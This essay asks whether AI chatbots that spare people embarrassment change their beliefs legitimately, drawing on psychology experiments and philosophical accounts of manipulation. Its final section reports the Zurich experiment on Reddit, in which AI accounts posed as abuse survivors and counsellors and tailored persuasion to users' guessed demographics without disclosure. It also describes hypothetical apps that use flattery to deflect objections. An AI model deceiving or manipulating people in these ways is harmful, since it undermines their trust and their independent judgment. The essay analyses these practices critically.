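# Is sparing people embarrassment a legitimate way for AI to change their beliefs?

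## Why changing one's mind can cost a person face

People often keep defending a belief after they have begun to doubt it, because taking it back in front of others is embarrassing. Taking it back may be easier with a chatbot that does not belittle them. Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which people discuss conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs with an AI, and on average the participants become less sure of those beliefs. The empirical question is how much of that change, if any, comes from sparing people embarrassment, and the ethical question is whether this would be a fair way to change someone's mind. Both answers depend on what the embarrassment is and what it does.

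A man has told his family for years that a certain vaccine is dangerous. He has argued about it at birthdays and talked a cousin out of an appointment. Then he reads something that makes him doubt it. He can admit this to his sister, who has heard the claim more often than anyone, to a doctor, or to a chatbot that has no part in his family life. The evidence is the same in each case, but he stands to lose far more face with his sister than with the chatbot.

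### Face, and how a correction threatens it

He stands to lose what is usually called face. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman observed that everyone in a conversation takes a "line", a pattern of words and behaviour that conveys how they see the situation and the people in it, including themselves. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. The man's line is that he is the one in the family who did the reading. Once someone takes a line, other people build their responses on it, and Goffman thought that the person then becomes, in a sense, stuck with it. If the man drops his line, other people's responses no longer fit, and he is likely to feel ashamed, and to feel worse because they can see it.

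The people around him usually help him avoid this. A group expects its members to protect one another's face as well as their own, so they let each other's lines stand and pay what Goffman called "lip service" to judgments they do not share. The sister may have stopped arguing years ago for this reason, leaving his claim unchallenged. Goffman also noticed that people mind humiliation less in front of those they will never deal with again. A chatbot session is a little like that, though less so if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations or someone else in the house can open the chat history.

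Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, distinguish positive face, the wish to be approved of, from negative face, the wish to be left free. A face threat is anything in a conversation that endangers either. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived* that corrections can endanger both. Telling someone "You have been wrong about this vaccine" withholds approval, and the advice that tends to follow, to get vaccinated, puts pressure on their freedom to decide. People whose face is threatened tend to disparage the speaker and then the message, which turns a joint attempt to find out what is true into a contest.

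People also feel resistance, called reactance, when someone seems to be taking a decision away from them. One form is counterarguing, which means thinking of or voicing objections to a persuasive message.

The man can lose face by admitting his error even if nobody corrects him. The teaching site eLanguages lists apologizing as a threat to the speaker's own positive face, since he admits a fault and asks for an acceptance that the other person may refuse. Saying "I was wrong about the vaccine" threatens his face in much the same way. The social cost of revision is the face he expects to lose by saying it, in other people's eyes or his own. The face-saving effect is the supposed increase in his willingness to revise his belief when that cost falls.

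### Commitment hardens a view

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reports the classic experiment on commitment. Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth. Each student answered after three others, who were working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, the others were only lights on a panel. On most trials the three gave the same plainly wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often the student went along with them, and varied what the student did before learning the others' answers.

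| Before learning the others' answers, the student | Mean errors, anonymous | Mean errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| wrote an answer on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.90 | – |
| wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students were much less likely to switch to the majority's answer after writing down their own. This helped them because their first answer was nearly always right and the majority was wrong. But writing down a wrong answer could also make someone less likely to change it, and commitment could keep the man from giving up his claim about the vaccine in the same way. The students had judged a line only seconds earlier, while a person in a family argument may have defended a belief for years. The experiment is therefore better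 evidence that commitment makes people less willing to change their minds than of how much it does so in a family.

The erased pad is the most relevant condition for AI, because the experimenters made it clear to these students that nobody else would ever know what they had written, and their errors still fell by a third. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to people's expectations of themselves. If they were right, a chatbot can remove the audience and still leave some loss of face, because the person still has to admit to himself that he was wrong. The unsigned sheet reduced errors as much as the signed one, and Deutsch and Gerard's "hunch" was that students felt someone might still read what they could not erase.

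### How observers judge people who change their minds

The man expects his family to think less of him. Experiments on observers bear him out only in part.

In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Kyle Fritz traces this research to 1979, when Allgeier and colleagues had psychology students read a stranger's answers to a survey on two occasions. The stranger seemed weaker, more indecisive and less reliable to students who saw the answers change than to students who saw them stay the same. Allgeier and colleagues called this "the waffle phenomenon".

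The largest set of studies is by Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017). *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes a typical one. Nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") or a practical one such as cost. They rated the politician, learned that the politician had switched sides, and rated again. They judged politicians who had started from a moral position to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started from a practical one. Even participants who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less of it.

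Kreps and her colleagues ran 15 such studies with nearly 6,000 participants in total, and the effect was modest. By Fritz's count, the difference in perceived hypocrisy was statistically significant in 11 studies and ran in the same direction in all 15. The difference in perceived effectiveness was significant in only 5. When a politician credited the change to a transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants saw more courage but just as much hypocrisy.

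Kreps and her colleagues compared people who had dropped a moral position with people who had dropped a practical one. Their studies therefore measured the added loss of face from having moralised, not the loss from changing one's mind rather than holding firm. A man who used to say that no decent parent would allow the injection has more to fear than one who used to say that the side effects were too common. In later experiments by Teeny and colleagues, reported by Kellogg Insight, observers were more likely to see hypocrisy when the change surprised them, and signalling beforehand that one might change one's mind lowered that risk.

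Fritz doubts that the studies support their gloomy conclusion. Participants read a few sentences about a stranger. They couldn't see the person's face, hear their voice or learn how they behaved afterwards, which is how people ordinarily tell a sincere change from a convenient one. A sister has all of that information, but she also remembers the cousin's appointment, so it is hard to say whether her knowledge would make her more or less likely to think the change sincere.

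When someone changes their mind about a matter of fact, observers can be kinder than the person fears. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) reports on 84 entrepreneurs pitching to investors. Only 20 backed down when an investor challenged something they had said, but their odds of reaching the final round were almost six times those of the rest. In a controlled version, 311 people read about an entrepreneur who had left labour costs out of his profit forecast. They rated him more intelligent when he corrected the forecast than when he insisted he was right (5.13 against 3.97 out of 7), but less confident (4.50 against 5.65).

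The advantage disappeared when the issue was a matter of opinion. John and colleagues showed 645 people someone who changed position on whether capital punishment deters crime. Observers thought better of the person's judgment when the question had asked for the available evidence and a research finding had prompted the change. They thought worse of it when the question had asked for a personal opinion and the person had changed position only after seeing another participant's opposite answer. Because the reason for changing varied along with the wording, observers may have been marking people down for giving way to a bad reason. Either way, whether the man loses face depends a lot on whether his family treats the vaccine as a question about side effects or about what kind of people they are.

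People can foresee these judgments. In another of the studies, participants correctly predicted that changing their minds in response to evidence would make them look more intelligent and less confident. John and colleagues argue that people resist anyway because backing down in public is embarrassing, and they tested this on 816 online workers. Each took a position on why an indigenous community in Chile was refusing a power company's money for its land, then read an interview that contradicted it. Of the workers who expected one person to evaluate their decision, 56.3% changed position, compared with 50.6% of those who expected twenty.

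That is the most direct evidence here for a face-saving effect, but it is weak. John and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.022), but it comes from a regression that also includes an interaction between privacy and how the workers earned a bonus. Comparing the two percentages directly, with about 408 people in each group, gives a p-value near 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The "private" condition still included an evaluator, so real privacy might have a larger effect. Another reason to want a replication is that Francesca Gino is one of the authors. After questions arose about data in some of her other work, a group of her collaborators set up Many Co-Authors to collect statements on where the data in all her joint papers came from.

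### Belief and avowal

All of these experimenters recorded what people were willing to say they believed, which may differ from what they actually believed. Embarrassment acts most directly on what people say, so sparing them embarrassment may change only that.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which a person accepts someone else's judgment as evidence about reality, from normative influence, in which a person conforms to what someone else expects and may say things he does not believe. John and colleagues explicitly allow for a person who has changed his mind in private but still maintains his old position in public. Fritz worries about politicians who do this because they fear being called hypocrites for an honest change of mind.

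Suppose the man ends his conversation with the chatbot by typing that the vaccine is probably safe. He may have thought so for months but felt unable to tell anyone before. He may have still believed the old claim when he started, read the evidence without having to prepare a defence, and changed his mind. Or he may have typed it just to end the conversation. The AI has changed his belief only in the second case, but the transcript could look the same in all three.

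Rating his confidence before and after does not settle whether he really changed his mind, because a rating is also a statement of belief made to a researcher. Better evidence would be whether the change was still there weeks later, or whether he booked an appointment. Confessing to a chatbot does not by itself make it less embarrassing to tell his sister.

### Four things that "non-judgmental" can mean

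Being non-judgmental means not expressing or implying a low opinion of people for what they believe. It does not require agreeing with them. Goffman noted that people can disagree openly without losing face, as long as each shows the other respect. But people who call an AI non-judgmental may mean any of four things.

- Less fear of being evaluated. The man does not expect the chatbot to think less of him or to tell anyone. Ballot and colleagues cite earlier findings that people do not fear evaluation by a computer and feel less need to manage the impression they make on it. This could hold even if the chatbot were curt.
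- Apparent neutrality. He assumes that the machine has no side in the family quarrel and earns nothing from vaccines. The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of taking a machine to be neutral, accurate and without motives. Deutsch and Gerard had a version of the thought in 1955: someone comparing two lines might well defer to a measuring instrument he believed infallible, and hardly out of a wish to please it.
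- Less urge to argue back. If the chatbot does not seem to be pushing him, he feels less reactance and spends less effort on objections. Some of the objections he no longer makes may have been good ones.
- A polite manner. The chatbot grants what is reasonable in his worry and does not lecture. All of this is in the wording, and a patient doctor could say the same words.

A source can be nonjudgmental, polite or neutral without being the other two. An anonymous web form doesn't judge anyone but isn't polite, and a sister may be gentle without being neutral. Ballot and colleagues therefore measured face threat, neutrality, threat to freedom and counterarguing on separate scales when they presented the same chatbot to some people as an AI and to others as a human. They suggested the model's politeness as a possible explanation but left it for others to test.

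If an AI makes people more willing to revise their beliefs because they no longer fear losing face, it may have removed an obstacle unrelated to the evidence. Or it may have used a weakness in a way that comes close to manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgment instead of engaging it. Whether the influence is legitimate may depend on what the AI is trying to get the person to believe or do.

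## The case that removing this cost is legitimate

The man would be embarrassed to tell his sister that he had been wrong about the vaccine, and he would be just as embarrassed if the vaccine were dangerous after all. If embarrassment keeps him from changing his mind, then something unrelated to the vaccine is deciding what he believes about it. The favourable view builds on this:

1. The embarrassment of giving up a belief is no evidence about whether the belief is true.
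2. A pressure on belief that is no evidence about its truth distorts a person's judgment.
3. Removing a distortion leaves the person freer to follow reasons.
4. So removing the embarrassment respects the person's reason.

The argument does not depend on the man changing his mind. Once he is no longer embarrassed, he might read the evidence and keep his belief.

### Testing the steps

Evidence for a claim is something we would expect to see more often if the claim were true than if it were false. Embarrassment about backing down isn't evidence, because it is no more likely when the claim is true. Embarrassment about holding a belief is different, because it pushes a person to drop the belief and can reflect evidence against it. A man who would blush to repeat his claim to an immunologist, for example, has probably guessed that she knows more than he does, and what she knows is evidence. Having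 defended the claim for years also suggests that he once had reasons for it, but he can weigh those reasons without being embarrassed, so the first step holds.

The second step is too broad, because a deadline or a bet can make people think harder about a question even though neither is evidence about the answer. The step holds only for pressures that favour one answer whatever the evidence. Embarrassment about revising does this, because it always favours the answer the person has already given. But someone who expects to be embarrassed by mistakes may also check more carefully before speaking, which could be good.

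Removing a distortion can also make a belief less accurate if a second distortion was cancelling it out. Suppose the evidence on some claim justifies 60% confidence. A man's embarrassment about backing down adds 20 points, and his habit of deferring to fluent speakers takes away 25 when a chatbot argues against the claim. He ends at 55%, close to what the evidence justifies. Without the embarrassment he would be less stubborn, but he would end at 35%, much further from what the evidence justifies.

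Even if removing the embarrassment frees the man to follow reasons, it may not respect his ability to reason. Someone who secretly gave him a calming drug might also get him to read the evidence with an open mind. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), a philosophical proposal for designing personal AI, examines which outside influences can change a view and still leave it the person's own. It finds only one general model, the practice of philosophy that goes back to Socrates, and it warns that digital rhetoric tends to undermine people's ownership of their views. Socrates' method is more likely respectful because the other person does much of the reasoning than because of privacy, since he questioned people in front of onlookers and often embarrassed them. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that removing the embarrassment is compatible with respecting the man's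 ability to reason and may help him use it. Whether the AI respects him also depends on what it does next.

### The ballot, the doctor and the book

People already accept several practices that spare them other people's judgment.

The secret ballot lets people vote without worrying about what an employer or a neighbour would think. John Stuart Mill opposed it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) because he thought voters should have to answer to the other people their votes affect. Most democracies decided that the pressure on voters did more harm than the accountability did good. But nobody talks to the voter in the booth, and a chatbot that argues about vaccines is more like a canvasser who has followed him in. The ballot also protects voters when they express a choice, which they may have made weeks earlier. It is therefore a good precedent for letting people say what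 they think without penalty, but a weaker one for persuading them in private.

Anonymous questions to a doctor are a closer comparison, since the person asking wants an answer and may not like it. Chatbots already fill some of this role. BJGP Life's *Post turing clinical relationships* describes patients, especially adolescents and young adults, who confide in an AI early on, partly because it feels low-risk and non-judgmental. According to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), University of Kansas researchers found that people preferred chatbots for embarrassing matters but wanted a human when they were angry.

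One difference is that a patient asking about a rash is usually embarrassed by the subject and has no public position to abandon. Another is that a doctor can lose their licence. The clinicians' blog St Emlyn's describes a patient with chest pain whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had a heart problem. His tests showed no sign of one, but the doctor could not change his mind. Digital Watch's *Yale expert warns against overtrusting AI health chatbots* reports that Shaili Gupta, a clinician at Yale, similarly worries that the features that make these chatbots easy to trust could make them dangerous. Feeling unjudged may make people more willing to ask, but it doesn't make the answer reliable.

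The closest comparison is reading a book alone. No one sees the reader's reaction, and people have always changed their minds over books without telling anyone. The psychologist Tom Stafford also compares models to books in *Language models are persuasive* (2025). He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and treats persuasive models as a continuation of that history.

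A chatbot is least like a book in how easily other people can check what it says. Everyone who buys a book gets the same text, so a critic can read it and publish a reply. One objection, from an essay published by Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), is that each AI conversation is private, unmonitored and never audited. That is too strong, since AI companies check some conversations for misuse, but an outside critic usually can't see what a chatbot told the man. Unlike a book, a chatbot can also answer his objections as he thinks of them. That makes it more useful if he wants to understand the subject, but it also makes him easier to mislead.

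### Who comes close to this view

Psychologists who study AI persuasion have suggested that it may work partly by sparing people embarrassment. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, note that people may be reluctant to admit doubt to another human on a sensitive topic, and that a private exchange with a model "lowers that social cost". They gave this as one reason an AI might persuade better than a person, but found no significant difference between the AI and human labels. *Just the Facts* (2026) likewise suggests that judgment-free, non-adversarial conversation may make people less defensive. Neither suggestion is a claim that sparing people embarrassment is fair.

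Stafford welcomes persuasive models because experiments suggest that they persuade mainly with evidence and argument, which he thinks is how people ought to persuade one another. If he is right about the experiments, that helps fill the gap in the argument's last step, since a person freed from embarrassment would then be given reasons. Ben Tappin, who studies political persuasion, holds that mass persuasion is not harmful in itself and that critics should compare a chatbot with whatever it replaces. His example in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* is a chatbot that wins voters over with accurate information and reasonable arguments, which he finds "not obviously harmful". The same comparison applies to the man. If he would otherwise have talked honestly to his sister, he may have lost something by using the chatbot, but if he would otherwise have kept his doubts to himself for another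 five years, he probably has not.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models shift influence back towards expert opinion, after social media moved it away. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him and welcomes the prospect. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the argument to Williams's essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". Moving people towards expert opinion is a different reason for approval, because it depends on what they end up believing. Someone who approves of sparing the man embarrassment only because he will then agree with the experts would have to object if the same gentle manner led him to disagree with them. The argument from removing a distortion gives no grounds for treating the two cases differently.

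### What the embarrassment might be good for

The best objection is that the embarrassment is useful. The man talked his cousin out of an appointment. If he can be wrong without embarrassment, he has less reason to be careful the next time he gives medical advice, and less reason to go back and tell his cousin. His discomfort partly reflects the fact that his family relied on what he said. Some beliefs are also part of loyalties that people value, to a church or a union for example, and a person may want it to be hard to argue himself out of them in an evening.

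Psychologists call this accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* describes it as partly a wish to avoid "losing face" before anyone who might be watching. The standard review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), examines when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Much depends on timing. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to focus on defending what they said.

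Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, showed both effects in one experiment. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side of the issue, 3 meant recognising competing considerations, and 5 meant beginning to relate them to one another.

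| Whom the person expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before stating a position | Complexity of thoughts written after stating a position |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| a liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| a conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know, they thought in more complex ways before taking a position and in simpler, more rigid ways afterwards. Taking a position made little difference to how people thought if they didn't expect to answer to anyone.

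The wider research is just as mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and finds many desirable effects on individual decisions. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which accountability improved people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. They also list studies in which it made people put more money into failing projects or accept specious reasoning. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, accountability did not reduce a bias in moral judgment. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said the forms that help involve an audience that people respect and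 whose views they don't know, and no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

### The reply

The man's situation is different. He took his position years ago, he knows what his sister thinks, and she is likely to ask him about the cousin. Tetlock's evidence suggests that an audience would now make him defend himself, so an hour without one should help him think. That hour also doesn't cancel what he owes other people. He still has to face his sister and his cousin, and knowing this in advance gives him a reason to be careful about what he tells them.

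A similar answer applies to loyalty, which can be a good reason to stay in a church or keep quiet at a funeral but is not evidence about a vaccine. Accountability to one's own side can also get in the way of accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* put advertising agency staff through a simulated copy meeting and found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Someone who values a loyalty can still look at the evidence first and then decide what to say and to whom. This answer is less convincing for a religious or political commitment that is partly a promise to other people, because the belief is harder to separate from the loyalty.

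The evidence for this reply is also limited. The participants had held their stated positions for only minutes, and the coders measured how complex their thinking was, not how accurate. Accountable participants reported only slightly more embarrassment than the others (3.85 against 3.41 out of 7) and were also more nervous, so the experiment cannot show that embarrassment in particular made their thinking simpler. Removing the audience only brought committed people back to about the level of people who never had an audience. The most complex thinking came from people who had no position yet and expected to have to explain themselves.

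A teenager who asks a chatbot about the vaccine before discussing it with anyone has no face to lose by revising her view, and might think harder if she expected to explain it to someone. She may also come to feel that the view is not quite hers to defend. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* raises this worry about teachers, who may feel less answerable for a decision when they can say the model suggested it. The case for sparing people embarrassment is therefore strongest for those already committed to a public position.

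### Whether another pressure takes its place

The argument also depends on the AI removing a pressure without adding one. In their experiment, Boissin and colleagues instructed the model to lower the participant's confidence in the belief. Participants may have gained from privacy, but they also faced a well-informed opponent arguing for one side. That may be fair if the arguments are good, but we can't conclude that it is fair just because the AI removed a distortion.

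People may also adjust their opinions to suit a chatbot. Among participants in the 1989 experiment who wrote down their thoughts first, those who expected to meet a liberal gave more liberal opinions than those who expected to meet nobody, and those who expected to meet a conservative gave more conservative ones. Tetlock told Beck that such shifts sometimes reverse once the audience is gone. A chatbot's opinion is often obvious from its first reply, so a man who no longer worries about his sister's approval may move towards the chatbot's view instead. Designers could also create this pressure deliberately. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) explores the use of AI agents to induce conformity in persuasive dialogue.

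The added pressure can also favour the old belief. Tappin discusses experiments in which people talked to an AI about a real quarrel in their lives. Those who talked to a flattering version came away more convinced that they were right, and less inclined to apologise, than those who talked to a non-flattering one. He points out that in one experiment the researchers had told the non-flattering version to regard the person's conduct as unacceptable, so part of the gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Even so, a chatbot that spares the man embarrassment by telling him that his doubts about the vaccine were perfectly reasonable may leave him surer of them.

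## The case that it exploits a lowered guard

When a chatbot spares people embarrassment, they may feel less urge to argue back and so accept bad arguments as easily as good ones. If its makers chose a gentle manner because people who feel safe are easier to persuade, a critic can object that they are exploiting a weakness, even if the chatbot puts no new pressure on anyone.

Philosophers described this kind of influence long before chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Kligman and Culver, who thought influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead works on the "manipulable features" of that person's motivation. It also quotes Claudia Mills's claim that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The critic's complaint is that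 the chatbot's kindness likewise causes people to change their beliefs without giving them a reason to think the new beliefs are true.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) come close to making this complaint about AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They list politeness, praise and mirroring among the ways a model can build trust and rapport, and they rank trust and rapport as an intermediate risk, below deception and above personalisation. Rapport makes people more receptive to sound arguments, but a manipulator can use it too. They also hold that AI systems have no feelings or bonds, so a warm manner can suggest a relationship that does not exist. The man's sense of safety may also be mistaken if the company keeps a record of what he types.

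### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation, and the main proposals give different answers about the vaccine chatbot.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert when the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The man can see that the chatbot is polite and that it is arguing for the vaccine, but he may not see that its makers chose the politeness because it would stop him arguing back.

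Susser and his co-authors also ask whether an influence exploits a vulnerability or helps to correct it. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, since labels openly help people think about what they eat. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is more doubtful, because it works on people who haven't noticed it. A defender of the chatbot would say that the man's embarrassment is the vulnerability and that a gentle manner corrects it. A critic would answer that the man is also vulnerable because he relaxes around anyone who is kind to him, and that the chatbot may be exploiting this to correct his fear of looking foolish.

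Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with theories of manipulation as trickery, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, as the influencer understands them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the chatbot's makers believe that the vaccine is safe and that embarrassment has no bearing on its safety, helping the man consider the evidence calmly moves him towards those ideals. They would be manipulating him if they gave him an argument they knew was bad, or made him feel the conversation was private when they knew it was not.

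This account also clears someone who sincerely believes the vaccine is dangerous and uses the same gentle manner to spread that belief. Other philosophers avoid that result by asking whether the belief or reason is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. By that standard, the makers of a vaccine chatbot would need to be right as well as sincere.

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by three conditions on an AI's output, without mentioning anyone's intentions. The output must be likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must be likely to "subvert or degrade" the person's independence of mind or the quality of their decision-making. A gentle chatbot that argues for the vaccine meets the first condition and may meet the second. Whether it meets the third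 depends on whether the man reasons worse when he feels safe, which is a question for experiments. If he reasons better, the chatbot has not manipulated him on this definition, whatever its makers intended.

Leaving out intentions is useful because a chatbot may be gentle without anyone planning to lower people's guard. Companies train models partly on which replies people like, and people tend to like gentle ones. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deals with this differently. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method shows those people reasons to agree. A company that rewarded soothing replies and never checked whether they made users accept bad arguments could be negligent in this way.

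### When using a weakness is exploitation

Taking advantage of a vulnerability is not always wrong. A teacher may wait to correct a shy pupil in private because the pupil will be less defensive, and few people would call that exploitation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe exploitation as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances for one's own gain. They note that the victim need not end up worse off, so the man could have been exploited even if he came away with a true belief and a vaccination.

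In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin proposed judging whether an influence is manipulative by asking whether it is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's "putative will", meaning what we would presume they want. A related question is how the person would react if they found out how the influence worked.

*Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer paper by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, illustrates this with two examples about a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, his friends parade fine martinis in front of him. He can see what they are doing and take it into account, so they have not manipulated him even if he gives in. In the second, friends who know he worries about his weight share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he is likely to see them. He decides to stay sober, which he agrees is the better choice. But if he later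 learned why they had shared the articles, he would feel manipulated, because the reasons he acted on, which he had thought were his own, were part of their plan.

The same question distinguishes two chatbots that both tell the man, "Plenty of careful parents have worried about this, and it's a fair thing to ask."

A public clinic runs one of the chatbots. On the opening screen, the clinic explains that it recommends the vaccine, that the chatbot will go through the evidence, and that staff wrote the chatbot to be courteous because people often find the subject hard to discuss. After the kind sentence, the chatbot answers the man's question, and he books an appointment.

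The maker of the other app markets it as a wellness companion and doesn't tell users that it earns a fee for every vaccination the app arranges. In testing, the company found that people often dropped an objection once they heard that it was reasonable, so whenever someone objects, the app tells them their objection is reasonable and then changes the subject. He books an appointment in this case too.

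The words are true in both cases and the result is the same, so neither the words nor the result can be what is wrong with the second app. The man knows the clinic's aim and can allow for it. The second app's maker profits from his trust, hides this, and reassures him instead of answering him. If he found out, he could be glad he was vaccinated and still object that the company had used kindness to stop him asking questions.

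Whether a technique is disclosed is also a separate question from whether its aim is good. If the app announced its fee and explained its technique, he might find it distasteful, but he would know to press for an answer. If the clinic hid its technique for his own good, it would be more like the friends with the articles. Susser and his co-authors would call that manipulative despite the good aim, but they would allow that the benefit might justify it.

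Once the chatbot has persuaded the man, asking whether he objects to its method is unreliable. He may approve because he now agrees with its conclusion, or object only because he resents losing the argument. It is better to ask him beforehand, and to ask whether he would accept the same method from someone trying to persuade him that the vaccine is dangerous. Alan Strudler considered an influence manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. Researchers could test for this by telling people in advance why a chatbot is gentle. If the effect disappeared, that would support the critic. If it survived, the critic would have to explain what is wrong with an influence that people understand and still accept.

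### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they publicly award it a "delta". The forum therefore already makes changing one's mind less embarrassing, and does so openly, through rules that everyone can read. Those rules also ban undisclosed AI, so members had reason to think they were arguing with people.

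From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, randomly assigning each post one of three kinds of reply, according to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. For personalised replies, a language model read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies and used a model to pick the best in a knockout tournament. It posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

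| Reply | What the model had to work with | Share awarded a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | the post and the guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | the post, plus training on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and the researchers reported that no user voiced suspicion that an AI had written them. But the rates exclude posts that people later deleted, which were more than half of the total. If people who had not been persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. A delta is also a public statement and may not match what the person believes. And because the users thought they were talking to humans, the experiment did not test whether people yield more readily to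 a machine that doesn't judge them.

Some of the persuasion may have come from lies. In late April 2025, the moderators told members about the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) and listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments in total, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

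The researchers told the moderators that this was "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". They apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The posters had agreed to let strangers try to persuade them under the forum's rules, but they had not agreed to invented stories of abuse or to a machine guessing their ethnicity and politics in order to choose its words.

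The moderators said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. The commission said it had no power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

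Others were harsher. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that the forum's members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The company later made "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

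The response to the moderators' announcement is about the closest evidence on record of whether people object once they learn how an influence worked. It drew some 1,500 comments, many about trust. The evidence is rough, because most commenters were probably not among the people whose posts the AI had answered, and some of the anger was about the fake identities. One reader of Retraction Watch saw no problem, arguing that the effect came from the words, whoever wrote them. That is a fair point about an argument, which anyone can check, but not about a claim to have survived abuse, which has force only if the abuse really happened to the speaker.

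Personalised replies did about as well as generic ones, so the guessed personal details seem to have added almost nothing. Susser and his co-authors would not treat that as an excuse. They argue in *Online Manipulation* that someone trying to influence others should be judged on whether they use concealment, target individuals and exploit weaknesses, even when the attempt fails.

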